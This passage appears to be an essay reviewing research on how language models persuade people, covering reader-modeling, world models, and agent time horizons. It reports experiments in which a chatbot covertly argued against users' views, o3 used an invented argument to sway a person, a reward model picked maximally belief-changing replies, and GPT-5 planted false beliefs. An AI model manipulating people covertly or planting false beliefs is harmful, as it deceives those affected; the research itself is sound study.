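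In the second experiment, people played the target and pretended to have preferences the researchers had assigned. With preferences hidden, o3 now succeeded in 51 percent of games and human persuaders in 34 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. With preferences revealed, o3 succeeded in 66 percent and human persuaders in 35 percent, a significant difference. In the hidden version, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game.

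So o3 could persuade people without asking what they wanted. The facts it revealed would have led the bot to choose o3's proposal in only 2 percent of these games. In one conversation with a person who wanted a school lunch menu with more options, o3 claimed that too many choices lead children to waste food, and the person changed their mind. That argument wasn't among the facts in the game and wouldn't have affected the bot's choice.

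People also made persuasion easier by sometimes saying what they cared about without being asked. When two proposals seemed equally good to them, they could choose the one the persuader preferred, whereas the bot would keep its first choice. Their choices were never worse for them than the bot's would have been, so they weren't simply being fooled.

A third experiment used people's real preferences, estimated from a survey. When o3 couldn't see the survey answers, it succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human persuaders. When it could see them, it succeeded 94 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for humans. In this experiment, knowing the listener did seem to help the AI a great deal.

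But the samples are small. After exclusions, the second experiment had 35 to 62 games per condition. In the third, o3 played 23 games with preferences hidden and 18 with them revealed. Most of the excluded games were ones in which the target's first choice didn't match their supposed preferences. If those games are included, the benefit of seeing the survey answers is no longer statistically significant.

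MindGames also provides evidence that volume alone doesn't explain persuasion. When the targets were human, the number of facts a persuader revealed didn't predict success, and in the second experiment longer messages were associated with less success. However, the count includes only the nine official facts, not anything o3 added about food waste.

The results for o3 may be out of date, since the model is from April 2025. The newer GPT-5 did well on a related task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, in which a model plants beliefs by moving people and objects. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, the model could send them both there, take Liam out, and then move Ava. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. But the characters know only what they have seen, and the model controls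 what they see. The task therefore resembles the revealed version of MindGames, at which o3 was already good, and doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions.

### A model of the average reader

A defender of the reader-modeling explanation can accept most of this. Knowledge of what most readers find convincing is also a model of readers, even if it includes nothing about the person in the conversation. A language model with this knowledge would choose more persuasive claims from the start, and learning the listener's age or political party would add little. Forecasts of survey experiments show that language models can predict average reactions well even when they predict individual reactions poorly.

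The best evidence for this reply comes from a *reward model* that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in 2025. It was a version of GPT-4o that learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a listener's belief would change. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the listener's belief most. This made the open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

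The selected replies contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough, because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here. Even so, the reward model was probably selecting for something besides the number of claims, such as better claims or a better way of presenting them. Adding personal data to the reward model made little difference, as we would expect if the reply is right.

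An experiment could separate the effect of choosing claims well from the effect of presenting many claims by keeping the number constant. Researchers could collect a few hundred true, relevant claims about an issue and show each participant 12 of them, in the same style and at the same length. One group would get 12 claims chosen at random. In a second group, everyone would get the 12 that a model predicted would convince most people. In a third, each participant would get the 12 that the model predicted would convince that participant in particular.

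If random claims persuaded people as well as selected ones, volume would explain the AI's advantage, and modeling readers would explain little of it. If claims chosen for most people did better than random ones, a model of the average reader would matter. Claims chosen for the individual would have to do better still to show that modeling that person adds anything. Repeating the experiment with four claims and with 36 would show whether selection matters more when there are fewer claims.

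### Next-token prediction or post-training

Even if AI systems persuade by modeling the average reader, they needn't have learned to do so from predicting text. The reward model, which did help by predicting listeners' reactions, learned from ratings that people gave before and after real conversations. Those ratings aren't part of a base model's training. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried something closer to next-token prediction. They trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study, but this added only 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

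The researchers also compared models of different sizes. To isolate the effect of next-token prediction, they gave a set of open models the same light post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in the computation used for text prediction added 1.83 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the same increase added 0.32 points, though the true effect could have been zero. The figure for all models together was 1.59 points.

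Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from scale.

That conclusion concerns the next improvement, but next-token prediction seems to supply a large part of the existing skill. Post-training affects how well a model uses it. The largest of the uniformly trained models used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, this amounts to 6.8 points, more than any post-training method in the study added.

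It's much less clear that this part consists of information about readers. A model trained on more text also knows more facts and writes better, and among the uniformly trained models, the larger ones made more accurate claims. Any of these differences could make a model more persuasive. The experiment also didn't include a base model. Even the lightly trained models had learned from conversations how to act as a chatbot.

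### Longer than one conversation

Most of the AI's effect on opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

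A chatbot that someone uses every day has more chances to learn about them than a stranger in a 14-minute conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had changed opinions by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

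This could be because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot, which would give it few chances to argue, however much information it had about them. Familiarity may therefore still help a chatbot persuade, but the experiment shows that weeks of contact don't make up for the lack of a sustained argument.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies hasn't carried over to the real world. Part of the reason may be that the studies pay people to keep listening. Outside a study, a persuader first has to interest people enough to stay, and having dozens of claims to make is little help if they leave after the second.

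## Persuading people compared with acting in an environment

The last step of the argument also implies that a language model can be persuasive without a model of how rooms, machines and markets change after an action. In 2021, AI safety researchers gave some reasons to expect AI to master persuasion before long-range planning. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, so the persuader doesn't have to look far ahead. An AI can also imitate skilled human persuaders. The listener's replies soon give some sign of whether the attempt is working, so developers can collect feedback on a huge number of attempts. Even if they waited a few days to ask people's opinions again, training would be much easier than for an AI that has to run a company, where it may take years to see the results of a decision.

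Later experiments partly support this. Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by using a reward model for quick feedback. Training the chatbots to imitate persuasive conversations barely helped, although they had already learned from a great deal of human writing. Quick feedback can also mislead, since most of the change in opinion had faded months later.

These reasons depend on how long a task takes and how easy feedback is to get, not on whether the task involves people or machines. Fixing a small bug in a program also takes minutes. Programmers have published many fixes that AI can imitate, and an automatic test can show within seconds whether a new one works. By the same reasoning, AI should also learn to fix small bugs early, and should learn to run a year-long political campaign late, even though a campaign consists largely of persuading people.

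### One letter and one computer task

Suppose one model has to write an appeal like the one about Rokia, and another has to move the charity's donation website to a new server. Each must predict several things.

| Writing the appeal | Moving the website |
|---|---|
| Whether readers know where Mali is | Whether the new server has the software the site needs |
| What they will doubt | Whether the copied database will open there |
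| How they will feel about the child | What happens to donations made during the copying |
| Whether they will give before putting the letter down | Whether visitors will reach the new site or the old one |

A mistake in the fundraising letter usually does limited damage. Readers who don't know where Mali is may still give, and a letter that gets money from one reader in twenty can be a success. The website has to work every time, and each step of moving it depends on the ones before it. If the move takes 20 steps and any failure ruins it, the chance of success is 36 percent (0.95²⁰) when each step works 95 percent of the time, and 82 percent when each works 99 percent of the time.

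The fundraising letter also doesn't have to be as accurate about the world as a command does. A claim that $20 pays for an hour of drilling only has to sound believable to raise money, but a wrong command fails however plausible it looks. This is probably the strongest argument that persuasion doesn't require a model of environment dynamics.

The calculation exaggerates the difference, however, because an agent working on a computer can see what each step did. If the database won't open, the agent gets an error message and can try something else, even if it didn't predict the problem. The letter's writer gets no reaction until it is too late to change the letter. Good predictions about the server matter most before steps that can't be undone, such as deleting the old database.

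### Text describes worlds too

Text contains information about objects as well as readers. If a story says that you took the only key out of a chest, the next sentence is unlikely to say that you find it there. A model that keeps track of the chest's contents will therefore have a lower loss. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues more generally that next-token prediction on varied enough data may teach a model about actions and dynamics.

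In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for this kind of information in BART and T5. These models had learned by restoring missing or scrambled text, a task closely related to next-token prediction. The researchers trained them further on transcripts of a text adventure called TextWorld, then used a probe to read from the models' activity whether statements about the game were true, such as "the chest is open" or "the key is in the chest."

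For T5, the probe got the state completely right for 96.9 percent of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8 percent for always guessing the most common state. It recovered the whole state of the game 53.8 percent of the time, while guessing almost never did. Much of this ability came from training on ordinary text. A version of T5 with no training on the game reached 38.9 percent, while models trained only on the game reached at most 14.4 percent.

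An intervention showed that the models used such information. One text described emptying the first of several beakers, and another described emptying the second. The researchers copied T5's activity for the second beaker from one run into the other, creating a combination that neither text described. With this change, 75.4 percent of the instructions T5 wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38 percent or less without it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as tentative evidence for an approximate model of the objects' states.

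Board games allow a more exact test, because the rules determine the board after every move. In 2022, researchers trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in lists of legal Othello moves. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, yet its top prediction was almost always legal. A probe could also read the contents of the squares from its internal activations, with an error rate below 2 percent. When the researchers altered this internal board, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

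A model can also make good predictions with a faulty map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues devised the Manhattan test that Teoh and colleagues later used. One of Vafa's transformers gave nearly perfect directions, but when the researchers forced detours on 1 percent of its turns, only about two thirds of its routes were valid. Incoherent models may cause more trouble in navigation than in persuasion, because a driver can't take a street that doesn't exist, while a reader may not notice that a letter makes inconsistent assumptions about what they already know.

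#### Language models as simulators

A more recent paper, *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tests directly whether language models can predict the results of actions. A model was given the interaction history and an agent's latest action, such as opening a drawer, and had to write the environment's response. The table shows how often the model's response exactly matched the real one.

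| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Text adventure | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Calls to software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The first two columns probably understate what the models know, since a correct response in different words counts as wrong. In the text adventure, GPT-5 went from 9 to 44 percent with three examples. That jump seems too large to come just from learning how doors and keys work, so GPT-5 may mainly have learned the game's phrasing.

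The last column is the most relevant to next-token prediction. The researchers trained a base model to predict the environment's responses in tens of thousands of recorded sessions. These sessions are still text, but they record actions along with their results. Similarly, Jung and An's small model became much better at predicting which headline readers would click once its training included the clicks. In both cases, the extra data supplied consequences that ordinary text often leaves out. Neither result suggests that text prediction works for modeling readers but not for modeling machines.

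Small errors could still add up over a long task. To check, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment:

consistency = success rate of replayed actions / agents' usual success rate

With the Qwen simulation, average consistency was 0.96 for household tasks but only 0.67 for shopping, where the simulation had to invent the store's search results. Starting GPT-4o's sessions with real search results raised its consistency from 0.56 to nearly 1. The main problem in shopping seems to have been that the simulation lacked information about what the store sold.

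Checking an imperfect simulation before an irreversible step was still useful. In the shopping environment, paying ends the task. When GPT-4o could check the predicted outcome up to ten times before paying, its success rate rose from 29 to 35 percent. GPT-5 improved less, from 51 to 53 percent, and more checks didn't always help.

Some developers now train models specifically to make these predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that learns to predict what an agent will observe after its next action in seven domains, including web search, phone apps and computer terminals.

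### The listener as an environment

Another objection is that a conversation is itself an environment, whose state is the listener's mind. The fifth link leaves listeners out of "environment dynamics", and a critic could call that exclusion arbitrary. A persuader who plans several messages ahead has to solve the same kind of problem as an agent working on a server. The value of a message depends on where it leaves the listener:

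value(message) = Σ p(next state | state, message) × value(next state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fundraiser is on the phone with a wary donor. Asking for money right away works 20 percent of the time, and otherwise the donor hangs up. The fundraiser could instead begin by asking what worries the donor about charities. This makes the donor trusting 60 percent of the time. A trusting donor gives 50 percent of the time when asked, and one who is still wary gives 20 percent of the time. The chance of a donation is then:

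0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

A fundraiser who considers only the immediate effect of each sentence will ask for money at once and raise about half as much as one who plans ahead. So persuasion over several turns does benefit from a model of dynamics, in this case of how a person changes in response to what is said.

But the fundraiser may not need to do this calculation. They might follow a script that opens with a question. A reward model could learn the same rule from results, since people rate their opinions at the end of a conversation and an early question can get credit for its later effect. Computer work has similar shortcuts, such as always making a backup before deleting anything. These shortcuts fail in unusual cases, such as when a donor finds personal questions intrusive.

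The remaining practical difference is that a persuader can't observe a listener's state of mind directly, whereas an agent can usually open a file to see what is in it. The persuader has to infer that state from what the listener says, and people may not know or admit what would convince them. In MindGames, o3 often skipped this step, yet it did reasonably well with human listeners. A short conversation with a cooperative person may therefore require much less planning than the formula suggests.

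### The opposite view

In *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Latent Space, Ankit Maloo argues nearly the opposite of the claim about readers. Maloo thinks language models are already well placed to succeed at programming and mathematics but poor at anticipating what people will do.

In Maloo's example, someone three weeks into a new job needs feedback from the lead designer, who has too much to do. ChatGPT drafts a polite message asking the designer to look at the files, with "no rush at all". A friend who works in finance thinks it's perfect. A coworker advises against sending it, because the designer will see "no rush" and put the request below everything with a deadline. The request is also vague about how long the review will take. The coworker suggests asking for 15 minutes before Friday and naming the specific problem.

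The friend judged the message as a piece of writing, while the coworker predicted what the designer would do with it. Maloo argues that post-training teaches models to write for people like the friend, because the people who rate answers see only the text. They reward politeness, and nobody checks whether the designer replied. Human experts learn from the results of what they say. For example, a negotiator who reveals too much gets a worse deal and may be more careful next time. Many of these lessons never appear in writing, so on this view a model trained on text also lacks an adequate model of its readers.

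The problem is worse when the other person has opposing interests. Maloo compares programming to chess, where both players see the whole board, and negotiation to poker, where each player has hidden cards and tries to work out the other's. The poker program Pluribus calculated how it would act with every hand it might hold, so that its bets revealed little about its actual hand. Maloo argues that a chatbot told to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently, and that a human opponent can test it, notice the pattern and exploit it. Telling the chatbot to consider its opponent's likely reactions may help, but it must first recognize that an ordinary-looking request is part of a contest.

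The message to the designer is only an illustration, since nobody sent both versions to see which got a reply. The coworker also knew this designer's habits, which ChatGPT didn't. The friend made the same mistake despite having plenty of experience with other people. Advice to give a deadline and say how much time you need is common in writing about office life, so a model could learn it from text.

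The persuasion experiments count against the broadest version of the view. AI systems changed more opinions than elite debaters did and raised more money than professional canvassers, and the experiments measured what people did after reading the AI's messages. But the participants had little reason to outwit the AI. A landlord negotiating a lease would have a reason to, so Maloo's claim about opponents could still be right.

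Maloo's proposed remedy of training models on what happens after they send a message also has some support. Hackenburg and colleagues did roughly this when they trained a reward model on changes in belief, and its success suggests that the earlier training had left room for improvement in predicting listeners. Maloo's complaint is also partly about post-training, and a base model that has read many office conversations might continue one in the coworker's style as easily as in the friend's.

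### Changing beliefs by moving things

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater and colleagues tested six models on tasks that require tracking both the state of the world and what someone believes about it. A typical goal has three parts: the laptop is in the reception, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The model can't tell Olivia anything. It can only move people and objects, or change an object's settings, such as a laptop's charge.

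One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to the reception. Olivia has to leave first because if she sees the laptop go, she won't have the belief the goal requires, even if everything ends up in the right place. The model has to predict where each object will be after each move and who will have seen the move.

The researchers built 120 goals and set each in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Some goals combined up to three beliefs, and some involved one character's beliefs about what another believes. Each task also had a version in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about where things were and what the characters believed. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

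| | Answered all the questions correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| People | not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini was the best at answering questions about beliefs but achieved only a third of the goals. Knowing what people believe after a series of events evidently isn't enough to work out which events would produce a given belief. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, though often on different tasks. It achieved the goal in 74 of the 102 tasks on which it got a question wrong.

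The comparison with people is rough. Forty participants each tried 15 tasks by dragging icons around a screen, because people in a pilot study had struggled with a text version like the one the models used. Anyone who couldn't pass two practice tasks was excluded. People were more consistent than GPT-5 across the five settings, which all had the same underlying logic.

GPT-5's score shows that a language model can combine predictions about objects with predictions about beliefs, at least in a very simple world. The characters in that world go wherever the model sends them, without considering why it sent them there. A real person in Olivia's place might refuse to leave, or guess that someone had moved the laptop.

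### What current models can do

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI agent's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that, in this update, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

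These are mainly software tasks. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, so the agent has to choose each action based on the results of earlier ones. Trial and error explains some of the agents' success. But METR also notes that AI agents often write code in one go where people would make repeated attempts, which would be hard without some ability to predict what the code will do.

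It may be possible to write one persuasive letter "without any model of environment dynamics", but the language models that now write such letters do have one. They have had extensive post-training, much of it probably on code and computer tasks, so their success doesn't show what next-token prediction achieves alone.

Horizon lengths are uncertain. For an earlier set of about 230 tasks, METR (2026) found that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

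Success on these tasks also overstates how well models do many jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's data and 41 times the estimate from Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

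Part of the gap may come from having to deal with people. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve working with others and have results that no program can score. An agent might code a new donation page perfectly but fail to notice that the fundraising team, who asked for "something simple", would hate it.

In 2021, the researchers predicted that persuasive AI might come several years before AI capable of long-range planning, and they were partly right about the timing. GPT-4o was already changing political opinions in early 2025, when the longest software tasks models could do were ones that take a person about an hour. Within two years, models were doing software tasks that take a person about a working week. But by long-range planning the researchers meant acting over months in several different areas, as a chief executive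 does, and a week-long software task doesn't test that.
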